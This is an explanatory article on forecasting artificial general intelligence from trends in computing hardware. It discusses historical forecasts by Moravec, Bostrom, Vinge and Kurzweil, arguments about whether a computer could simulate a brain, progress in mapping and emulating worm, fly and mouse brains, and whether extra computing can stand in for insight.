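# Forecasting artificial general intelligence from trends in computer hardware

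## What the forecast claims and the terms it uses

Hardware-based forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) extrapolate the growth of computing power to predict when machines will match the human mind. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human can. People have made such forecasts since the 1970s. The basic reasoning is that computers get faster and cheaper at a steady rate, and that a human-level mind needs a finite amount of computing, since a brain of about a liter and a half is enough to produce one. On this reasoning, available computing will one day reach the amount needed, and anyone who knows both amounts and the growth rate can work out when.

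The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's processing speed. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom's low estimate for the brain was 100 trillion, which is 67 times as fast, or about six doublings. Those would take six years if speed doubled every 12 months and nine if it doubled every 18. Bostrom gave the range 2004 to 2008, and allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. The method is appealing partly because it tolerates errors in its inputs. At those growth rates, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only three to five years.

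The calculation estimates when a piece of hardware will be available, and further assumptions are needed to treat that date as a forecast of artificial general intelligence.

### Three claims that people run together

- **(a)** Faster computers make machine intelligence more likely.
- **(b)** Hardware sets an earliest plausible date.
- **(c)** Hardware sets the date.

Claim (a) requires only that machine intelligence is possible and that extra computing helps somebody build it, for instance by letting researchers run methods that used to be too slow and compare them by experiment. It doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power or a smooth trend in hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued for it from the history of flight in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." A designer with a strong engine can get something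 crude into the air and improve it, whereas one with a weak engine must get the wings nearly right from theory alone.

For (b) to hold, there must be a minimum amount of computing below which no program would work, however clever. The forecaster has to know roughly what that minimum is and when the best-funded project could afford it, since an earliest date concerns whoever gets there first. A brain estimate shows at best that a certain amount of computing is enough, given the right program. A better program might need less, so (b) also assumes that engineers will not beat evolution's efficiency by much. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made this assumption when he called it probably "foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before there is hardware as powerful as a brain. He allowed that a weaker computer might run the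 same mind slowly, but he thought it much more likely that writing the software would take many false starts, and that success would therefore come only on hardware well beyond the brain's power.

Even people who accept that AGI requires a minimum level of hardware may not know what that level is. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while another suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If speed doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap takes about 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 50.

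Claim (c) requires everything that (b) requires, and also that the software arrive with the hardware or after a predictable lag. Moravec (1998) makes this claim explicitly in *Power and Presence*, writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power." His evidence, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is that programs had improved about as fast as researchers got faster machines. For example, text-reading programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 million instructions a second, and learned new typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 million.

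The economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether, if the speed of the typical researcher's computer drives progress, a funder could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that people and ideas also limit the pace, in which case the hardware curve alone doesn't determine the date. The blog Bayesian Investor, which regarded hardware as probably the most important factor, still estimated 10 to 30 years between the first use of human-equivalent computing and full human-level AGI, to allow time for training and testing many candidate systems. With a short, well-measured lag, the forecast would still be roughly (c), but a lag of anywhere from 10 to 30 years makes it closer to (b).

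A reply to Moravec from his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, shows that the claims are separable. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, which contradicts (b). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would get there even with a billion times the processing power, which contradicts (c). But he granted that the shortest path "may well include" the million-fold increase Moravec wanted, which is (a). Refuting (c) therefore does not refute (a), and even good evidence for (a) is not evidence about dates.

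### The target and the units

Forecasts of AGI use different definitions, so a date means little without knowing what it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work in many different fields. The report also shows how much the wording matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years between targets that sound alike. Bostrom and Vinge were forecasting intelligence above the human level.

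A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a machine does each second. A machine that runs at 1,000 FLOP/s for a minute does 60,000 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) is three orders of magnitude above 10¹². Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows from 100 to 400 in four years has a doubling time of two years.

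Older forecasts use different units. Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and estimated the brain's at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Instructions differ from FLOPs because an instruction may only move a number from one place to another, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. According to the research organization Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and cost about $26,000 in 2025, which is roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. Ten thousand H100s running at their rated speed for 100 days would do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though in practice chips run slower than that.

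### Three curves that look like one

The speed of a chip, the computing a dollar buys (price-performance), and the computing used in a training run can grow at different rates. Chip speed can grow faster than price-performance because faster chips can also be more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, so Epoch AI finds it about 37 times more cost-effective.

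Training compute roughly equals the money spent on chips times price-performance times running time. Changes in budgets can therefore keep training compute from following price-performance for decades. AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines by the 1970s, $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, and personal computers after that. Moravec calls the result "the long stall." From 1960 to 1990 a dollar bought ever more computing, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. A forecaster who in 1960 correctly predicted the whole price-performance curve could still have badly overestimated the computing power AI researchers would have in 1990.

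Since then the gap has reversed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Developers make up most of the difference by running more chips at once and training for longer.

"Moore's law" doesn't help in choosing between the curves, because people use the name for several different things. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Both claims are about density, not speed or cost. Bostrom proposed keeping the name but redefining the law as exponential growth in price-performance, meaning computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

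### Reading a growth rate

Authors express growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude a year, and each can be converted into the others. For example, a yearly factor of 1.49 has a base-10 logarithm of 0.173, so the quantity grows by 0.173 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by 0.173, or about 1.7 years.

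The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, calculates a rate from two points on a curve by subtracting the logarithm of the earlier value from that of the later one and dividing by the years between. By Moravec's figures, for instance, the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. That is six orders of magnitude in 40 years, or 0.15 a year, so it doubled every two years.

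| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to grow tenfold | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.26 | 0.10 | 10 | Kurzweil, computer power in the early 20th century |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 0.15 | 6.6 | Moravec, computer power in the 1950s to 1970s |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 0.20 | 5.0 | Moravec, the 1980s |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 0.30 | 3.3 | Moravec, the late 1990s |
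| 5.2 months | 5 | 0.70 | 1.4 | Epoch AI, training compute since 2020 |

The choice of curve greatly changes the forecast, as the fourth column shows. If a forecaster thinks AGI needs a thousand times more computing than is now available, reaching that amount would take about 20 years at the second rate in the table and a little over four years at the last.

### Where the argument came from

Histories of the idea usually begin with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but he did not derive that date from a hardware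 trend. He expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, yet thought the machine would probably still have to do a vast number of things in parallel. He also held that its designers would first need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both.

Moravec introduced the curve. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was hopelessly slow even for his work on simple stereoscopic vision. His 1976 essay has all the parts of the modern forecast. Moravec estimated that the brain does about a million times the work of the mainframe. A small computer somewhat weaker than the mainframe cost about $1,000, so a million dollars would buy only a thousand of the million machines required. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected a mass market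 in processors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy all million machines by about 1986.

By 1998, Moravec was instead asking when a humanlike machine would become cheaper than a person, since he argued that nobody would have an economic reason to build one before then. He set the price of its computer at roughly $1,000, which meant the 2020s on the trend at the time. This price requirement made his date later, because the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power and would pass it within a decade.

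Vinge presented the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely on this trend" in hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This prediction is (c), and he also states (b) in the same essay.

Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 1999 with his best-seller *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which the press profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001) credits with reviving a languishing debate about machine intelligence. An appendix to his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the mathematics. In it, he estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and that $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2023. His curve is steeper than an exponential because he treats the doubling time as shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to one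 year by its end.

Kurzweil was more careful about what such a date means than his reputation suggests. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and gave a separate date for the software, 2029. Although this looks like (b) plus a second forecast, his position is closer to (c), because both dates depend on the hardware curve. He expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain, and he expected scanning to improve quickly because it runs on massive computation.

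Forecasters still use this approach. Sarma and colleagues describe "compute-centric" models, which project from processing power, investment in hardware and the computing used to train AI systems. In early 2026, the central estimates from these models fell in the 2030s.

### The steps of a forecast

Anyone who wants to make such a forecast, or to check someone else's, has to go through roughly these steps:

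1. State the target, and say which of (a), (b) and (c) the forecast is meant to support.
2. Check that known physics and chemistry allow a machine to reach the target.
3. Ask what more computing can achieve while nobody understands how the mind works. For (c), the answer has to be nearly everything.
4. Choose the curve (chip speed, price-performance or training compute), decide whose budget counts, measure the growth rate, and judge how long it can last.
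5. Estimate how much computing the target needs, with a range.
6. Divide the gap, in orders of magnitude, by the growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year. Carry the uncertainty in both through to the date.
7. Correct for better algorithms, data and training methods, which lower the amount of computing needed while the hardware improves.
8. Compare the result with what earlier forecasters got when they used the same method.

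## Check that known physics and chemistry allow a thinking machine

Claim (a), that faster computers make machine intelligence more likely, can be true only if machine intelligence is possible. The usual argument that it is possible starts from the brain:

1. Human brains produce intelligence.
2. Brains run on ordinary physics and chemistry.
3. A large enough computer can simulate ordinary physics and chemistry as accurately as anyone needs.
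4. Therefore a large enough computer could do what a brain does.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a more careful version, which he calls the emulation argument. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (by which he means within centuries), and that an emulated brain would be an AI of at least human level. He concludes that such an AI will exist before long unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. His second premise makes both a claim about physics and a prediction about technology, and the two need separate evidence.

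Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to fit that description. The brain would be an exception if a nonphysical mind acted on its neurons, as René Descartes believed. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence for the stronger claim that it acts on neurons in this way, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. If Descartes were right, some neurons would fire without a chemical cause, and neuroscientists know of no such case.

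Chalmers also gives an argument that doesn't depend on simulation. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too long and complicated to repeat. These replies concern how hard the task is, not whether it is possible.

### Whether a computer can simulate a brain

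In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that a simple idealized computer, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. Their conjecture is about procedures, but a brain is a physical object. The physicist David Deutsch turned the conjecture into a claim about physics in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). In his version, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, using a finite rule and only a finite part of its machinery at each step. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system.

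A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate every system in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously. A voltage, for example, could have infinitely many decimal places, and a computer can store only finitely many. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He argued, based on what is known about the forces in nature, that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A quantum computer does some tasks faster than a Turing machine but can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though very slowly.

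A useful simulation of a brain doesn't have to be perfect, because brains are noisy. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that storing more digits can make the rounding error as small as needed. The error only has to be smaller than the noise from heat, stray electrical activity and unreliable synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. For example, 17 binary digits can divide a range of 100 millivolts, roughly the swing in a neuron's voltage when it fires, into steps of less than a microvolt. That is smaller than the background noise in electrical recordings from brain tissue, which is tens of microvolts.

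Brains are probably also chaotic: tiny differences grow, so an emulation would soon diverge from the original. But the original brain would also diverge from itself if it could live the same minute twice with different noise. An emulation can therefore have the same abilities as a brain without reproducing its exact sequence of thoughts.

Deutsch regarded his principle as an empirical claim, comparable to the conservation of energy. A well-tested physical theory that implied an uncomputable process would refute it, though no single experiment could do so directly. Premise 3 is therefore about as secure as current physics.

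Knowing that something can be simulated in principle also doesn't tell us how much computing power the simulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model that averages over groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that tracks single molecules. If only the molecular model worked, premise 3 would still be true, but it would have no practical use.

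Emulation is practical only if most of the fine detail doesn't matter, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who emulates an old computer copies its stored bits and ignores its electrons, because the logic doesn't depend on what each electron does. Turbulent fluids have no scale below which detail can be ignored, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small eddies. Nobody knows whether brains have such a scale or, if they do, where it lies. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might have to include the states of proteins.

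### Penrose and non-computable thought

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects premise 3. Like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, he starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that if a mathematician's reasoning followed such rules, the mathematician could still see that the unprovable statement is true, so the rules can't have captured the reasoning. Since a computer program is a set of formal rules, he concludes that no program could do everything the mathematician does.

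The argument's weak point is that Gödel's theorem guarantees the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. To see that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules governing their own brain are consistent. It is hard to see how they could know this, since people make mistakes in mathematics and can't inspect those rules.

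Penrose also needs a physical process that could do what no program can. He looks for one in quantum effects in the brain, and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these occur in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in 2000 with estimates of decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys a quantum state. As Sandberg and Bostrom summarize the estimates, such states in neurons would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neural activity takes milliseconds or longer. Even the longest of these times is about ten billion times shorter than a millisecond. Hameroff and others answered that mechanisms in the cell might protect quantum states for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond those involved in all chemistry, and nothing in neurobiology that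 seems to require them.

Even if Hameroff is right that microtubules hold quantum states for long enough to compute with them, Penrose's conclusion would not follow. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored a single quantum bit, no ordinary computer could simulate them fast enough, but a large enough quantum computer could. Deutsch showed that a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can. Penrose's claim that no computer can reproduce thought therefore requires physics beyond present quantum theory, and he has proposed some.

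Even if the brain relies on the physics Penrose proposes, a thinking machine remains possible. Chalmers points out that Penrose still considers the brain a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physics. But the forecast from hardware would be much weaker, because we couldn't use the speed of ordinary chips to measure progress toward such a device.

### Searle and understanding

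The philosopher John Searle raised a different kind of objection in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person answers written questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. Searle argued that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything, even if the program copies the workings of a brain.

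Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so it can't show that a machine will fail at translation or any other task whose results people can check. Searle compared simulated thinking to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. The comparison may be apt for consciousness, but simulated thinking can still produce a real proof or bridge design.

Chalmers avoids the dispute over Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by a system's behavior, as the RAND definition of AGI also does. The objection matters much more for other questions, such as whether an emulated person could suffer.

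### Copying a brain

Premise 3 implies only that a suitable program exists, and somebody still has to find it. The approach that needs the least new theory is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working software copy of it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this requires an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbors. Researchers would need accurate models of the parts and enough understanding to tell which details matter, but they wouldn't need to know why a circuit has the shape it has or how the whole brain produces intelligence.

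The work falls into five steps, and faster computers speed up some of them much more than others.

| Step | What it involves | Do faster computers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Fix the tissue with chemicals, or freeze it, so that its fine structure survives | Hardly |
| Scan | Cut the brain into very thin slices and image them all, at a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers | A little, but microscopes and tissue handling set the pace |
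| Interpret | Trace every neuron, find the synapses, and work out the type and strength of each | Greatly with tracing, much less with strengths |
| Simulate | Run the model, with a simulated body and surroundings | Directly |
| Validate | Compare the model with recordings from living animals | A little, since the recordings come from laboratory work |

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies needed for brain emulation by what drives their progress. Mass-market demand funds faster processors and larger memories regardless of interest in brain emulation, and demand for video games funds better simulated bodies and surroundings. Research budgets fund microscopy and models of neurons. But few people outside brain emulation need to handle huge numbers of tissue blocks or infer a synapse's properties from an image. Sandberg and Bostrom consider progress on these specialized tasks the hardest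 to forecast. They add that extra money can quickly buy more scanning or computing but does less to speed up neuroscientific understanding.

Computing has most visibly improved the interpretation of the data. Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. They credit faster electron microscopy and AI that traces neurons through the images. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost about $10 trillion.

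Much of the expense of mapping a brain comes from people checking the AI's tracing of neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for checking by hand. Newer tracing methods make at most a tenth as many errors of the most important kinds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this brings the cost of checking down to about the cost of imaging, at least for pieces of brain around a cubic millimeter in size.

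### The roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986 after 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so the researchers traced neurons on printed images with colored pens. The map combined parts of five worms and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles.

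Home computers can now easily run a model of the worm's whole nervous system. Yet as of 2025, nearly forty years after the map appeared, the best models reproduced only a few of the worm's behaviors. The main reason is that the map shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to the signals it receives. Researchers have made the electrical measurements needed to determine those responses for only a small part of the worm's nervous system.

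One team activated neurons in the worm's head with light and tracked how the signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different paths from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

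BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, shows how modelers work around missing measurements. It covers 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell. Its virtual worm moves toward a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. The modelers checked five neurons against direct electrical measurements and inferred the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the model works the way a worm does.

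Another group left out most of the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the error kept falling with more data as it had so far, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, which a faster computer could not supply.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 a consortium of laboratories published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. A map of an adult male's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons, followed in September 2026. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The effort took ten years and included 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

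In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a female fly's brain that controls a simulated fly body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model's wiring, with roughly fifty million synapses, comes from the scanned fly, but the behavior of individual neurons is assumed. Under a simple standard rule, each neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model has no rules for changing its synapses, so it can't learn or form memories. By Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, an invertebrate emulation should be able to learn, and ideally it should retain what the animal had learned before the scan.

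A realistic walk is also poor evidence that a model copies the animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington connected the roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A flexible enough layer between brain and body can produce the right behavior from almost any wiring.

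Many popular demonstrations have a similar weakness. After the release of the male map, programmers connected it to video games such as Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of these demonstrations did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other songs.

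Comparing a model's internal activity with that of a living animal is a stricter test, and some fly models have begun to pass it. In 2024 Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus and colleagues guessed that the fly's visual system is for detecting moving objects, and trained a network with the same wiring to detect them. The activity of its simulated neurons agreed with recordings from real flies watching movement.

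*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, by the science reporter 许 (2026), describes a follow-up that the Janelia team presented in November 2026. The researchers linked the nerve-cord map to a detailed body model. They connected each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This is better evidence than a lifelike gait, though the test covers one kind of movement and the model relies on training to fill in what the map lacks.

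### Mice and humans

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A human brain sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked 104 neurons in it.

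Recording the activity of living neurons is further behind than imaging dead brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and image dead tissue, but they have to record from a living brain without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect recordings of mammalian brains to remain sparse for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn in small animals how to infer a neuron's behavior from its structure, then apply that knowledge to larger brains. If such inference proves unreliable, a complete mouse connectome would not be enough to build a working mouse brain.

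Computing power is already much closer to what a mouse emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip exceeds. The chip's memory is too small by a factor of about four to seven, so the model would have to be split across several chips, with data moving quickly between them. Researchers have also used large clusters to simulate networks of simplified neurons near the scale of the human brain. These simulations show that the hardware can handle models of that size, but nobody has a human connectome to simulate.

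In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were the most likely obstacles to large-scale emulation. For small animals, the obstacle has instead been a lack of biological measurements. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain on a supercomputer, produced useful tools and data. But several of its original goals also proved harder to reach than expected, according to an essay accompanying the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

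### Why possibility gives no date

The evidence for the three premises is good, though premise 3 is of no practical use without scale separation. If the premises hold, AGI is an engineering problem with at least one solution, and more computing makes that solution easier to reach. For instance, researchers emulating a brain can trace neurons faster and test more models against their recordings. This is enough to support claim (a).

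This argument doesn't support a date, because its premises were as true when Good wrote in 1965 as they are now. A forecaster can't use them to decide whether to expect AGI in 2000 or 2100. They don't establish an earliest date either, since other designs might need less computing.

Chalmers accepts the argument that a thinking machine is possible, but he wrote in 2010 that extrapolating hardware was a poor guide to when one would arrive, because the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away." That estimate depends on progress in microscopy and neuroscience as well as computing.

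The order in which these technologies mature would also affect how much warning people get. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if computing power is the last to mature, emulations of larger and larger animals will appear as computers improve, and people will have time to prepare. If scanning resolution, interpretation or neuron models come last, powerful enough computers will already exist, so emulation could advance from simple animals to humans quite suddenly, and people would not be able to predict that breakthrough from the hardware trend alone.

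## Ask whether faster computers can replace missing knowledge of the mind

Whole brain emulation avoids the need for a theory of intelligence by copying a brain. Researchers who build an AI from scratch have nothing to copy, so they must find a program that works. Claim (a) assumes that extra computing makes such a program easier to find, even for people who don't understand how minds work.

As an extreme example, a program could play Go perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, and its author would need to know only the rules. But this would take far more computing than exists in the world. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), uses this example to argue that insight is in some sense a way to do already possible things with less computing. A forecaster needs to know how much insight a realistic increase in computing can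 replace.

### How extra computing saves insight

The simplest way to use a faster computer is to run a known method at a larger scale. A chess program, for example, can look more moves ahead without any new ideas. But ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, matched keywords and returned canned replies, so a computer a billion times faster would only return the same replies sooner. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Mark Xu suggests that each algorithm has a range within which more computing improves it, and that gains shrink steeply beyond that range. On this view, new algorithms matter largely because they have a wider range.

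Computers can also search for designs that nobody has thought of, though trying every possible design soon takes too much computing. If a design has 12 parts and each part can be any of 10 types, there are 10¹² combinations to try. A million times more computing would allow only six more parts. Moravec pointed out in 1976 that designing in stages takes much less computing. Four groups of three parts need 1,000 trials each, or 4,000 in all, plus some planning. A computer would have to be 250 million times faster to try all 10¹² combinations in the time those 4,000 trials take. But somebody has to know how to divide the problem, and the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design.

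Faster computers also let each researcher run more experiments. Moravec made a stronger claim, that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and were merely too slow to use. McCarthy called this "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. By Moravec's figures, a mainframe took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel picture, and human vision might apply about a thousand such operations in sequence. Processing one picture should therefore take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had known the method, he could have demonstrated it.

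McCarthy was right that nobody had the program, but slow computers were one reason nobody had found it. If each picture takes two days, a researcher can process about 200 a year. On a machine a million times faster, the same researcher could test a hundred versions of a program on a thousand pictures each in under five hours.

Researchers can also use extra computing power to save their own time. Moravec estimated that programs run through a Lisp interpreter needed 10 to 100 times as much computing as hand-written machine code, but good programs were easier to write in Lisp.

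### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers have repeatedly underestimated what computing can do. He attributes this to the length of a research project. Over a few years, the available computing seems roughly fixed, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialized ones. The built-in knowledge can even make a program more complicated and harder to scale up.

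Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build programs around how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that used more computing beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

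He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. But somebody had to invent effective versions of them. For example, by the time programs mastered Go, computers were thousands of times faster than they had been for chess in 1997, yet search alone had not been enough. Go programs also had to learn, by playing against themselves, to judge positions.

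Sutton picked his cases after the winners were known, so we can't use them to estimate how often a general method fails to appear. They do suggest which kind of method is likely to win if it appears. He also describes neural networks for vision as keeping a little human knowledge, such as convolution, the use of the same detector at every position in a picture. Later work relied even less on built-in structure. A former member of an Oxford vision group, quoted in New Savanna (2026), spent months on clever hand-designed network structures, but in early 2021 a simple system with far more pretraining did better.

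### Repeating what evolution did

A computer that could repeat what evolution did might produce intelligence with very little insight from its programmers. They would test many simulated creatures and breed from the best.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes this argument from Chalmers's argument that engineers should be able to match evolution by some method because they have foresight.

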